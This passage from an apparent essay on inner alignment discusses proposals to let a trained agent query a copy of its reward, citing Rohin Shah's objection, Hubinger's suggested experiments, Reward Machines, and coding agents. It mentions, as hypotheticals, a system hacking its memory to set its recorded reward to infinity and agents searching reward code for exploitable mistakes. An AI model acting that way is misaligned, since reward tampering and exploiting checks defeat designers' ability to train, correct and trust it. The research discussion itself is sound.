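Rohin Shah's objection was more basic. He doubted that an intelligent system would consist of separate planning and reward parts. Even if it did, he argued, the reward specifies the best behaviour in every situation. The planning part receives only the answers to its own queries, so its plans would fit any reward that gives the same answers. His example was a reward identical to the intended one, except that it gives the highest rank to outcomes in which the system hacks its memory and sets its recorded reward to infinity.

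A copy can't guarantee the right goal, but it can still be useful. The network could query the module after training, so a shooter considering a push to 50 could check the score and see that the move earns nothing. Training the network to use the module is harder, because the reward doesn't favour doing so if a fixed habit wins just as often during training. The planning proposal avoids this problem because the search evaluates every option with the known reward, whether or not doing so helped in training. But the reward's code must then be able to read the predicted states, and MuZero's predicted states are internal lists of numbers with no fixed meaning.

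Another participant in the discussion suggested collecting samples where r and r′ are most likely to differ. Hubinger replied that the trainer may not know which situations will arise after training, so can't be sure of sampling the ones that matter.

No published experiment seems to have tested the main proposal by training a network that can query a copy of its reward and then checking its behaviour in new conditions. In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, Hubinger proposed a simpler test, in which experimenters include the reward in an agent's observations and check whether it learns to optimise that signal. The proposed extensions include adding noise to the signal or replacing it with a random function of the reward.

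*Reward Machines* (2020) offers a partial answer to his question. It argues that there is less reason to hide the reward from an agent than to hide how the environment works, and gives the agent the reward's structure as a small machine. After each step, the machine outputs the reward function that applies next. The aim is to learn good policies faster, so success wouldn't show what the agent pursues outside its training conditions.

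The language-model proposal is the closest to recent practice in training coding agents. The agents in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* read a written description of what the designers want, but they cannot see the code that computes their reward. If they could query that code, they could also look for its mistakes.

The designer can test directly how a policy generalises, whatever the training method. For the shooter, this means moving the goal, giving the policy the goal's new position, and counting how many shots go in.
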